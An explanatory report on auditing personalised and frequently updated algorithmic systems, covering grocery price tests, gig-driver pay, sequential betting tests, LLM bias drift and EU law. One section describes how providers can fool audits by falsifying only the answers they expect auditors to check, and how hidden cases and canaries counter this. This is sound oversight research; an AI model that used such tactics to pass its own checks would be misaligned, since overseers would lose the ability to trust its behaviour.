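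In September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart, an American grocery delivery app, and chose the same store. They put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and sent in screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 supplied usable records. The app showed 74% of the items at more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. One store in Washington had five prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Fourteen of the shoppers sat in one room and got similar results to the rest, so differences in location don't explain the gaps.

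The researchers then tested whether a shopper's age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the price of a given item. None made a significant difference. This fits Instacart's reply, quoted in *Study shows that Instacart was charging different amounts for the same items*, that the price tests were random and used no personal demographic data. But it is weak confirmation, because each store had fewer than 40 usable shoppers on average, and the researchers didn't ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests, which covered three of the five stores.

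For the same basket in Seattle, Groundwork Collaborative lists only three totals: $114.34, $119.85 and $123.93. If the software had set every item's price separately for each shopper, nearly all the totals would have differed. It looks as if the software sorted shoppers into a few groups and gave each group its own price list. Even if it sorts them at random, it can charge one person more for everything in her cart. How much this costs her depends on how long she stays in the group. Groundwork Collaborative's estimate of a $1,200 difference per year for a family of four depends on the same family always paying more. If the software reshuffled the groups every week, most of that difference would cancel out.

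Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the tests (Fortune, 2025). The volunteers had never learned how the software chose their prices, and they didn't need to, because shoppers were angry that the prices differed at all. An explanation would have mattered more if people had accepted random price tests and objected only to prices based on personal data.

Pay is harder to test this way. Forty shoppers can put the same eggs in their carts and leave without buying them, but a trip offer disappears once one driver takes it. Drivers at the same table also have different cars, bonuses and work records. If the platform learns from refusals, a driver who turns down trips for the test changes the record that may determine her next offer.

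### Inventing the people

Researchers can control what is in people's records by using invented people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. A language model operated each account, acting as a person whose background and politics were set by one of 14 fixed descriptions. It decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The 80 accounts with the same description had the same instructions but didn't all show X the same age, gender or location.

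The researchers wanted to measure

Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *b*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *b*]

where *Y* is an outcome such as the share of political posts in the feed, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are two values of a visible trait, and *b* is a way of behaving. A comparison of real users aged 25 and 55 would change both *s* and *b*. It therefore couldn't separate X's response to their ages from its response to what they click on.

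Averaged over all 14 descriptions, changing a visible trait made almost no difference. But the effects varied between descriptions by more than chance would explain, and some went in opposite directions. If X showed more political posts to one type of user when their age was higher, and fewer to another, the average effect could be zero even though X was responding to age in both cases. About twice as many individual effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance, so perhaps half of the significant ones are flukes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that X responds to these traits than of how it treats any particular type of user.

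Researchers can't do the same with hundreds of invented drivers, because each would need a licence, a car and passengers, so studies of pay have to use records of real trips.

### Taking out time and place

A regression can approximate a paired test. It estimates how much each mile, minute, hour of the day and district adds to a trip's pay, then subtracts those amounts from the actual payment to leave a residual. If pay doesn't depend on the driver, each driver's residuals should average close to zero.

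Suppose each driver has 100 trips, and the residuals within a driver's own trips have a standard deviation of $2. Chance alone would then give the drivers' averages a standard deviation of $0.20. If the actual standard deviation of those averages is $1, differences between drivers account for a variance of 1 − 0.04, or 0.96, which is about 19% of the variance that time, place and distance leave unexplained.

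The 19% covers everything about a driver that the records leave out, such as her car, where exactly she waits and which offers she declines, so it isn't proof of personalisation.

Controlling for too many factors can hide harm. If a platform sends some drivers mainly to badly paid districts, a regression that controls for district removes the effect of those assignments on pay. An overseer should run the regression with and without district. If a gap between drivers disappears when district is included, the company should have to explain how it decides which drivers get trips in which districts.

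Public data often can't support even this much. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a 2021 survey of Chicago drivers, with nearly 3,000 usable answers for most questions. Hourly pay differed by race, health insurance, time with the platform and weekly hours, but not significantly by age or education. The drivers reported their own earnings, and the researchers couldn't separate discrimination from other differences between the groups. They also trained a model on 81 million trips to imitate the platforms' passenger fares, and its typical error was $5.35 a trip. With errors that large, the model can help compare average fares, but it can't show that a particular passenger was overcharged by a dollar.

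### Which mistakes, and for whom

When a system gives yes-or-no answers, an overseer can also count its mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg want firms to publish an *error profile*, which gives the rate of each kind of mistake for the whole population and for each important group. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person it is about, and false if it is wrong from society's point of view. Lending to someone who won't repay is therefore a false positive, and refusing someone who would is a false negative.

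Suppose a lender assesses 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, it lends to 15 people who won't repay and refuses 5 who would. In the second, it lends to 5 who won't repay and refuses 15 who would. The lender is 80% accurate for both groups, but it refuses three times as many people who would repay in the second. Cofone and Strandburg note that a similar pattern led many people to call COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, racially biased.

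They propose that a lopsided error profile, or a disparity between groups, should require the firm to disclose further details in stages unless it can give a good reason for the imbalance. Criminal courts, for instance, rightly prefer freeing the guilty to convicting the innocent. But a lender may refuse too many people simply because it loses money on a default, while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. The error profile thus shows what the firm has to explain and gives the overseer figures for checking the explanation.

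Publishing these figures carries little risk of gaming. An applicant can't work out which feature to change from knowing that the lender wrongly refused 15 people in a group, and a rival can't work out how to build the model. The profile can also help test a firm's claim that it needs secrecy to prevent gaming. Successful gaming produces false positives, so the claim is weaker if the firm already tolerates many of them.

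A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't directly count how many refusals were mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or estimating these errors from test data. They argue that a firm with no error profile for an important decision has failed a minimum standard. The lender can still report what share of each group it accepts, since that doesn't require knowing who would have repaid.

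Error profiles work better for loans and job interviews than for pay. Nobody can say whether a $14 offer is a mistake unless a law or contract sets the right amount, so an overseer checking pay mostly has to compare outcomes.

### How far a platform can move people

A platform may also change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause by changing its algorithm:

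P = sup over *f* in F of (1/*n*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))]

Here F is the set of changes the firm could make, and "sup" picks out the one with the greatest effect. The sum runs over all *n* people. For each person *u*, *z*(*u*) describes their behaviour or outcome now, and *z*_f(*u*) describes what it would be if the firm made change *f*. Dist measures the difference between the two in whatever terms the overseer cares about, such as minutes of viewing or dollars of pay.

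The app that suggests a 20% tip receives 20% on average, and each point added to the suggestion raises the tip by half a point. If the app could suggest anything from 0% to 30%, dropping the suggestion to zero would lower tips by 10 points, and raising it to 30% would increase them by 5. If all customers respond alike, the app's performative power over tips is 10 points. An overseer who had tested only the 30% suggestion would know that it was at least 5 points.

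Any single experiment gives a lower bound on P in this way, and the overseer doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to achieve or how its model works. P also limits how much the firm could gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that takes people's reactions into account can reduce its prediction error, compared with one that only learns from past data, by no more than a fixed multiple of P. Which of these methods the firm uses therefore hardly matters when P is tiny, but when P is large, the overseer has good reason to demand a learning explanation disclosing the method.

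Personalisation increases this power. In the earlier example, each applicant would fake up to 40 points to get a loan. A single cut-off of 600 affects only applicants with true scores between 560 and 600, who add 20 points on average if their scores are evenly spread. A lender could make every applicant fake 40 points if it could set each person's cut-off 40 points above her true score. Competition reduces the lender's power because applicants can go to a lender that asks for less. In a simplified model with two identical firms, that power falls to zero.

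### An experiment on web search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power over web searches. They chose the subject because the European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes.

The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter that could alter a page of Google results before the user saw it. For each new search, it randomly either left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks with it installed, and the researchers analysed 45,625 of them.

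When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Google's performative power over clicks on that result is therefore at least 19 percentage points for these users. The table gives the losses as a share of the result's original clicks.

| What happens to the top result | Clicks lost |
|---|---|
| Moves down one place | 44% |
| Moves down two places | more than 50% |
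| Shopping box appears | 23% |
| Advertisements and box appear | 44% |
| Moves down one place and box appears | 53% |
| Moves down one place, and advertisements and box appear | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches where Google normally shows a box, which made up 3.2% of the data. Powermeter never added anything to a page, so the researchers calculated the effect of boxes and advertisements by hiding the ones already there.

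Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Click records alone would therefore seem to support several different rankings, much as data from a stable model never count as evidence against it. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension put them there, so Google's ranking wasn't arbitrary.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, and only 1.1% of the clicks were on Bing, the other search engine in the study. Randomising every search provides hundreds of comparisons per person, which improves precision, but 85 acquaintances still don't represent all users. Reassuringly, the Commission had found an effect of similar size in Britain when a result moved down two places. To protect privacy, Powermeter never stored what people searched for, so nobody can use its data to find out whether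 people follow the ranking more readily when they search for, say, medical advice.

A high measure of a company's power shows what the company could do, but not that it has done anything wrong. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured Google's power without needing an explanation from Google, but judging how Google uses that power requires knowing what it trains its ranking to achieve.

An extension may also miss part of the effect in a system that learns. *Outer Limits* (2026) presents a similar tool that replaces Reddit posts on the participant's screen and doesn't send the resulting votes and comments to Reddit, so the site's algorithm can't react to them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment inside a video platform, where the algorithm could react. The researchers changed at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about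 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%, and the recommender adapted to the change. A test that shut out the algorithm's reaction could have found a much smaller effect.

### Records that only the provider holds

That experiment needed the platform's cooperation. So would a randomised test of pay, because no browser extension can change what a driver earns. Some of the most useful evidence exists only inside the company:

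- the training objective, including whether the company scores new models on past data or on what happens after release
- the personal data that the system uses, and what it infers from them about each person
- logs of experiments on subjects, including the offers they refused and the offers they might have received instead

*Logged counterfactual exposures* would supply the last item. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that whenever a system chooses partly at random, it should record an alternative it could have shown and the relative probability of the two. Researchers could then estimate the effect of showing one instead of the other, even if unrecorded factors influenced both the options and the user's tastes.

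Such a log could show whether a difference in pay was due to chance. Suppose one driver is offered $12 for a trip and another is offered $14 for the same one. If the log shows that both drivers had an even chance of either offer, the platform was running a random trial. If it shows that the first driver had a 90% chance of $12 and the second had a 10% chance, their expected offers were $12.20 and $13.80, and the platform was treating them differently. To learn why, the overseer would still need the list of personal data and an explanation of how the platform uses it.

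Outside records can help keep the log accurate. If the platform logs 100 offers as even chances of $12 or $14, but the drivers' screenshots show that 80 were $12, the log is almost certainly false.

Companies may object that all this would reveal trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a firm can disclose much, such as the sources of its data, without helping rivals much. For the rest, a court can limit access to the other side's lawyers and experts, or a judge can examine the records in private. Auditors and unions that see confidential records have their own interests, so Cofone and Strandburg advise looking at who pays the auditors. They also suggest that representatives such as unions might owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent.

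## How to audit a system that changes after the audit

An audit describes one version of a system on one date. An auditor might find in March that a platform pays men and women equally for the same trips. If the platform retrains every night, it will have replaced that version about 90 times by June, and the auditor's report won't show whether the finding still holds. Regulators often assume that it does. New York City, for instance, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

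### How long one audit lasted

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this assumption on language models that companies use through a provider. It defines the *temporal validity* of an audit result as how long the result accurately describes what the audited model name returns.

Facchini gave each model a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, and asked whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and their name, which signalled gender and origin. Each model assessed each of the 216 profiles 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, again a year later, and again five weeks after that, making 248,400 calls in total.

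By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available under the same name and through the same service. Providers had retired two, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service that Facchini used. The remaining model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose dated name is supposed to denote a fixed version. In 2025 it had offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. A year later the difference was about €13,000, and an advantage for French names over White American ones had disappeared. The preference for elite universities barely changed over the next five weeks.

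Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed significantly over the year, but no single effect did under the strictest test, which accounts for there being only 36 founder names. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they can't explain the difference. But Facchini's program didn't record in 2025 which model actually answered. OpenAI might have changed how it ran GPT-4.1, which Facchini calls version drift, or put a different model behind the name, which would be product drift.

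All 16 runs, across five providers, favoured founders from elite universities, but the form of the bias sometimes changed between model versions, so earlier evidence about it no longer applied. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

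Three test dates are too few to show how long an audit result stays valid. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew noticeably within five weeks, but Facchini repeated each model's test only once and so couldn't rule out ordinary variation between runs. Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes rather than at fixed intervals.

Auditors need to know about changes made after the audit. The providers' stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months' notice for models in the study but gave three. Google announced in a changelog that requests for one Gemini model would go to its successor, but the responses didn't indicate the switch. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model.

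Facchini's method detects change but not personalisation. Every call started with no memory of earlier ones, so the audit couldn't show whether a model treats returning users differently.

### Approving updates in advance

An auditor could also work out beforehand which updates would leave its result intact. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, develop a theory of this. They mainly study the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

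μ(*f*) = |P(*f*(*x*) = 1 | first group) − P(*f*(*x*) = 1 | second group)|

Here *f* is a model, and *f*(*x*) = 1 means a decision in favour of person *x*. A lender that approves 60% of men and 54% of women has a gap of 0.06.

The provider gives the auditor a sample of people with the current model's decisions about them, along with *F*, the set of models it might switch to. The auditor then looks for the *prospect class*, which contains the updates that would keep the gap about the same:

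{*f* in *F* : |μ(*f*) − μ(*f*\*)| ≤ ε}

The tolerance is ε, and *f*\* is the model in *F* whose gap is closest to the current one. If *F* includes a model with a gap of exactly 6 points and the tolerance is one point, the lender could switch to any model in *F* with a gap between 5 and 7 points.

The auditor must know *F*, but doesn't need to know how the current model works. An earlier approach required an updated model to give the same answers as before on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu note that this rules out almost any real update, because a model that matches all those answers is very likely to be nearly the same model.

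The auditor can try every model in *F* on the same people, so it doesn't need a separate sample for each. It does need a larger sample when *F* is larger, because some model is more likely to look acceptable by luck. To find one acceptable update in a finite set, the number of people needed is on the order of

(18/ε²) × log(8|*F*|/δ)

where |*F*| is the number of models and δ is the accepted chance of error. With a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% chance of error and 1,000 possible updates, this comes to about 86,000 people. A million possible updates would take about 136,000. Halving the tolerance would quadruple either figure. Finding every acceptable update, instead of just one, can take more.

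Most real sets of models are infinite, because a developer can adjust a model's weights by any amount. For these, Ajarra and Basu define the *SP dimension*, which measures how many different patterns of decisions across the two groups the models in *F* can produce. Their main result is that

*F* is auditable if and only if SP(*F*) is finite

and that the sample must grow at least in proportion to SP(*F*)/ε². In other words, a limited sample is enough to find an update that preserves the gap only if there is some limit on how variously the permitted updates can treat the groups. If the provider reserves the right to switch to anything at all, no sample is large enough.

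In tests with 1,000 people's decisions, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on reoffending records and 0.8 points on students' results. Both errors exceed the researchers' tolerance of half a point.

An update can keep the gap the same without keeping the system fair. Because μ is the same whichever group is ahead, the lender could switch to approving 54% of men and 60% of women. It could also cut approvals to 16% of men and 10% of women. The theory assumes that the same kinds of people keep applying, so an approved update could still widen the gap once applicants respond to it. The theory also covers change but not personalisation, since an update that cut one woman's pay and raised another's by the same amount could leave the group figures unchanged.

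### Testing without a fixed end date

If a provider can't list its updates in advance, the auditor can keep testing, but ordinary significance tests are badly suited to repeated use. If the system is fair, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the auditor runs it once, as planned. An auditor who tests a fresh batch of records every month has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps recalculating an ordinary p-value after every new case is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

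An auditor can treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the system works properly, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so growth in the auditor's money is evidence against it.

Suppose a platform claims that at least 90% of its trips pay the legal minimum, and an auditor who suspects that only 70% do bets against the claim. After checking each trip, the auditor multiplies its stake by the probability of that result if 70% of trips pay the minimum, divided by the probability if 90% do. A properly paid trip multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. An underpaid trip multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If exactly 90% of trips pay the minimum, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more than 90%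 do, the auditor loses money on average.

Say the auditor finds that trips 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 16 were underpaid.

| Trips checked | Underpaid so far | Auditor's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $1.10 |
| 10 | 3 | $4.65 |
| 13 | 4 | $8.44 |
| 15 | 5 | $19.69 |
| 16 | 6 | $59.06 |

For a false alarm rate of α, the auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 1/α. At 5% that is $20, which the auditor passes on the sixteenth trip. The guarantee is

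P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the claim is true

To see why, suppose an auditor had a 10% chance of reaching $20 and stopped betting when it did. It would then end with at least $2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with $1. Because the guarantee covers every moment at once, the auditor can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

An auditor can also choose the next case based on what it has already found. Zhou and colleagues use this approach to search for groups that a system serves badly. They audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor given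 the location of the failures in advance needed only about 15 to 25 cases to prove them.

Passing such an audit is weak evidence unless the search was thorough. In the simulation, auditors that sampled evenly across known groups often passed a faulty system. The method can reveal mistreatment of any group that makes up at least a set share of cases (5% in the experiments), but it doesn't test how the system treats a particular person. It also assumes that the system stays the same during the audit.

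### When the system changes during the test

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, show that a similar test can continue through retraining. It tests the claim that every version of the model treats two groups equally on average, so the false alarm guarantee holds however often the developer updates the model. In one experiment with census data, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. Their test detected the change while keeping false alarms within the limit, whereas repeated ordinary tests produced far too many. Their test may still miss a brief gap between the groups.

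A long record of good behaviour can delay detection if the auditor always bets the same way. Suppose the platform underpays 10 of the first 100 trips, as its claim allows, then retrains and starts underpaying 30%. By the time of the update, the auditor's dollar has shrunk to about a thousandth of a cent, and it will take roughly 95 more trips to reach $20. An auditor who started betting on the day of the update would need about 20 trips.

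Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the initial dollar among bets that start at different times. An auditor that knew when updates would happen could set aside 10 cents for each of the next ten. The bet on the new version would then have to grow 200-fold, which would take about 35 trips. Notice of updates therefore helps the auditor even if the provider doesn't explain what changed.

An auditor can also use bets on individuals to check a personalised system. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes how to bet separately on each of many data streams. A stream could be one driver's trips. With 1,000 drivers, the auditor could keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% by waiting until any one driver's stake reaches $20,000 instead of $20. If the platform underpaid 30% of a driver's trips, this would take about 64 trips instead of 20. The number of observations needed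 roughly quadruples each time the difference to be detected halves.

This test relies on the legal minimum, so it can't show whether a driver got $12 because the platform had inferred that she would accept it. The auditor also has to choose the right measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a poor choice may leave almost no chance of noticing a change, though the betting method lets the auditor switch measures after learning more.

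Auditors can also use betting to compare a new version directly with an approved one. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send the same prompts to both versions, score the replies for a quality such as toxicity, and test whether the scores differ by more than a set tolerance. They tried the test on versions of Llama 3 whose safety training they had removed. With no tolerance for change and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

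To make this comparison, the auditor needs access to the approved version, which Facchini mostly no longer had after a year. The comparison covers change but not personalisation, because the auditor's prompts carry no user's history. A change that affected only 2% of users might also leave the scores within the tolerance.

### A provider that behaves well for the auditor

All these tests assume the auditor sees the same behaviour as everyone else. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scams in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads they turned up. The library looked cleaner to the regulators, although Meta hadn't introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

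Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite this case and calculate how few answers a provider may have to falsify if it knows which cases the auditor will check. Suppose an audit covers 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the limit. The provider can pass by changing two answers. Unlike the bouncer in the nightclub example, who invents a reason for a real decision, this provider falsifies the decision itself.

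Their protocol hides the audited cases among many others:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider records its decision on every case and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and looks up the answers through *private information retrieval*, a technique that prevents a database's owner from learning which records someone has read.

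The auditor also includes *canaries*, which are cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer. A false answer to a canary exposes the provider. With *k* canaries, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*N*)ᵏ

where *m* is the number of falsified answers, *N* is the number of candidate cases, and *q* is the chance that the provider doesn't recognise a given canary.

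In one test on reoffending records, a model had a 16.4-point gap between racial groups, and the researchers set the limit at half that. To meet that limit, a provider that knew the 1,389 audited cases had to falsify 39 answers. When the audited cases were hidden among 2,778 candidates, the researchers calculated that it would falsify 156. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching it rose from 68% to 90%.

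This improvement depends on the provider's caution. The 156 changes remove the whole gap, so the provider is likely to pass whichever cases the auditor picks. A bolder provider could falsify only 78 answers, which would bring the gap across all the candidates down to the limit. The canaries would then be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit, because 78 of 2,778 is the same share as 39 of 1,389. But it would have a roughly even chance of failing, which a provider that knew the audited cases could avoid.

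The protocol requires little computation. A lookup took about 28 milliseconds in a database of 128 mebibytes. The provider doesn't have to alter its model, but it must process every candidate case, which is the main burden. The protocol also assumes that a regulator can force the provider to take part, and that the candidates resemble the people the system normally serves. Otherwise, a provider could pass the audit and treat everyone else differently.

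The protocol doesn't handle changes to the system. The provider commits to one set of answers, so the auditor has to start again after an update. The protocol also offers little help with small groups. In a test on hate speech data where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, even 50 canaries had less than a 3% chance of exposing the provider.

Adapting the protocol to personalised pay would require basing candidate cases on real drivers and their histories. Drivers' screenshots of their offers could then serve as canaries, and a union could collect them without telling the platform which drivers they came from. This would work best for offers that don't involve chance, since a platform that runs random trials could blame a mismatch on the trials.

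### What the auditor needs from the provider

**Version records** show an auditor which version of a system made a decision. Facchini recommends that every response from a language model identify the model requested, the model that answered, and a technical fingerprint of how the provider was running it. Auditors should keep equally careful records of their own tests, including the exact prompt, the currency and any rounding rules. The change in GPT-4.1 would have been much harder to interpret if Facchini hadn't kept the original prompts.

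A personalised system can treat a driver differently as her history grows, even if its code stays the same. The platform would therefore have to record the history and inferences it used for each offer, along with the version number. It would also have to keep working copies of old versions so that the auditor could compare a new version with an approved one.

**Notice of updates** lets the auditor know when to start a new test. It should come before the old version is withdrawn, so that the auditor can run both versions on the same cases. Auditors shouldn't rely heavily on promises in a provider's documentation, because OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. But notice of every update would be of little use for a platform that retrains every night.

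**A stated limit on updates** makes nightly retraining easier to oversee. The platform might promise that, however it retrains, a driver's record of refusals will never change her offer for a given trip by more than 50 cents. The auditor could test this continuously by having the platform calculate offers for the same trip with different records. The platform would have to give notice only if it wanted to exceed the limit. Because the promise applies to each driver, it would restrict personalisation as well as changes over time, unlike a limit on the average gap between groups.

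## What the law requires platforms to explain

European law requires platforms to give explanations but not to promise any limit on their updates. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about anyone, including borrowers and drivers, and a newer directive specifically covers platform work.

### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22 lets them contest decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued that the information need only describe how a system works in general. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice required more than this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

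A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her a poor credit risk. According to the judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet explained little to her. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked an expert what information she would need. The expert's list included her data, the formula and the value the company had given her for each factor. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated with the same rule.

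The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. That is a counterfactual explanation, so a company may be able to meet this duty with a decision explanation and an outline of the rule. The ruling doesn't require the company to disclose how other people fared or what the developers trained the system to achieve.

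A company that gave the woman a made-up rule would break the law, because it has to explain what it actually did. She still couldn't tell from her own file that the rule was made up. But if a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, so they could run the comparisons that she can't.

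Suppose a platform tells a driver that it would have offered her $12 rather than $10 if she had refused eight of her last twenty offers instead of two. This explanation might well satisfy the court, and she would learn that her refusals affect her pay. But the figures would hold only for her record and for that day's version of the system.

### Uber in the Dutch courts

Drivers had already used Article 15 against Uber, which runs its European business from Amsterdam. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with London drivers who wanted to know how Uber and a rival, Ola, matched them with passengers, calculated fares and scored them for fraud. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, reports that the companies had to disclose which factors they considered and how much weight each had at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete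 enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies could withhold only some details as trade secrets.

The rulings covered pay as well as dismissals. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court counted the calculation of prices as an automated decision and ordered Uber to explain how its upfront pricing used drivers' personal data and profiling. That is mainly a rule explanation and does not include outcomes. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also did not accept PDF files as a machine-readable copy of drivers' data. This helps with measuring outcomes because a union can pool spreadsheets much more easily than PDFs.

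The court limited the right to decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. The limit matters less for pay, because no employee could seriously review an offer in the moments before a driver sees it.

In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to comply with an order to explain its dismissal of two drivers and owed them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had instead sent more detail about a human review that the appeal court had already found to be symbolic. The judge thought that Uber might be withholding information to avoid revealing its business model. ADCU is the union that brought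 the case with Worker Info Exchange, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, confirms the ruling and the sum. At €4,000 a day, the penalty represents 146 days of delay. A platform that retrained every night would have replaced its policy 146 times in that period, while the drivers were still waiting for an explanation of the original policy.

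In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, a far larger penalty but again over drivers' accounts and not their pay. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that worked on the case, says that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, with no human involvement. Uber's earlier fine for failing to inform drivers properly was €10 million. The drivers complained in 2020, so the authorities took six years to rule on decisions that had suddenly cut off people's income.

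In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international organisation filed a collective claim over Uber drivers' pay in the Amsterdam District Court. The claim covers about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Richardson reports that its main allegations are that Uber's pay and work allocation systems make significant decisions automatically, in breach of Article 22, and that Uber unlawfully used drivers' data to develop its AI. The claim seeks an injunction, as well as compensation based on estimates of lost income that the claimant commissioned. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* adds that the court should make Uber show how it calculates pay. The page also says that an investor is funding the case for a fee of up to 25% of any compensation.

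Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations. It repeated that it doesn't base offers on a driver's behaviour and said that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

If the denial is true, it rebuts the charge that Uber learns the lowest offer each driver will accept. It may not rebut the rest of the claim, because software can make a significant decision about a driver while treating her the same as everyone else. To test the denial, the court would also need Uber's records of the offers drivers refused.

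### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that support human decisions as well as those that decide alone, and expressly includes the pricing of individual assignments. Four of its duties relate most directly to pay.

| What the platform must do | Explanation required | Outcomes required |
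|---|---|---|
| Describe the main parameters and their relative importance (Article 9) | Rule | No |
| Evaluate the effects of decisions at least every two years (Article 10) | None | Yes, but with no set measures |
| Explain any decision, and review it on request (Article 11) | Decision | No |
| Report working hours and income on request (Article 17) | None | Averages only |

Article 9 covers personalisation directly by requiring platforms to describe in writing how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences decisions. If Uber doesn't use refusals, its written description would have to leave them out, and a false description could bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, the GDPR's upper limit for large companies. Workers' representatives get a detailed version, and national authorities can ask for one at any time.

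The "relative importance" of a parameter could still mislead them. Suppose a driver's record of refusals doesn't affect 900 drivers' offers but lowers each offer to another 100 drivers by $2. The average effect across all 1,000 drivers is 20 cents per offer, so a platform could truthfully rank the record far below distance, time of day and traffic.

The platform must also update its description before it makes changes that affect working conditions. The directive doesn't specify whether nightly retraining counts as a change. If it does, drivers would get a new document every day. Otherwise, the stated weights could gradually become wrong. The directive also doesn't require a full learning explanation. Platforms must disclose the aim of a system that monitors workers, but the list of required disclosures for systems that make decisions doesn't include the aim. A platform could therefore name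 every input to its pay system without disclosing whether it trained the system to fill trips quickly or as cheaply as possible.

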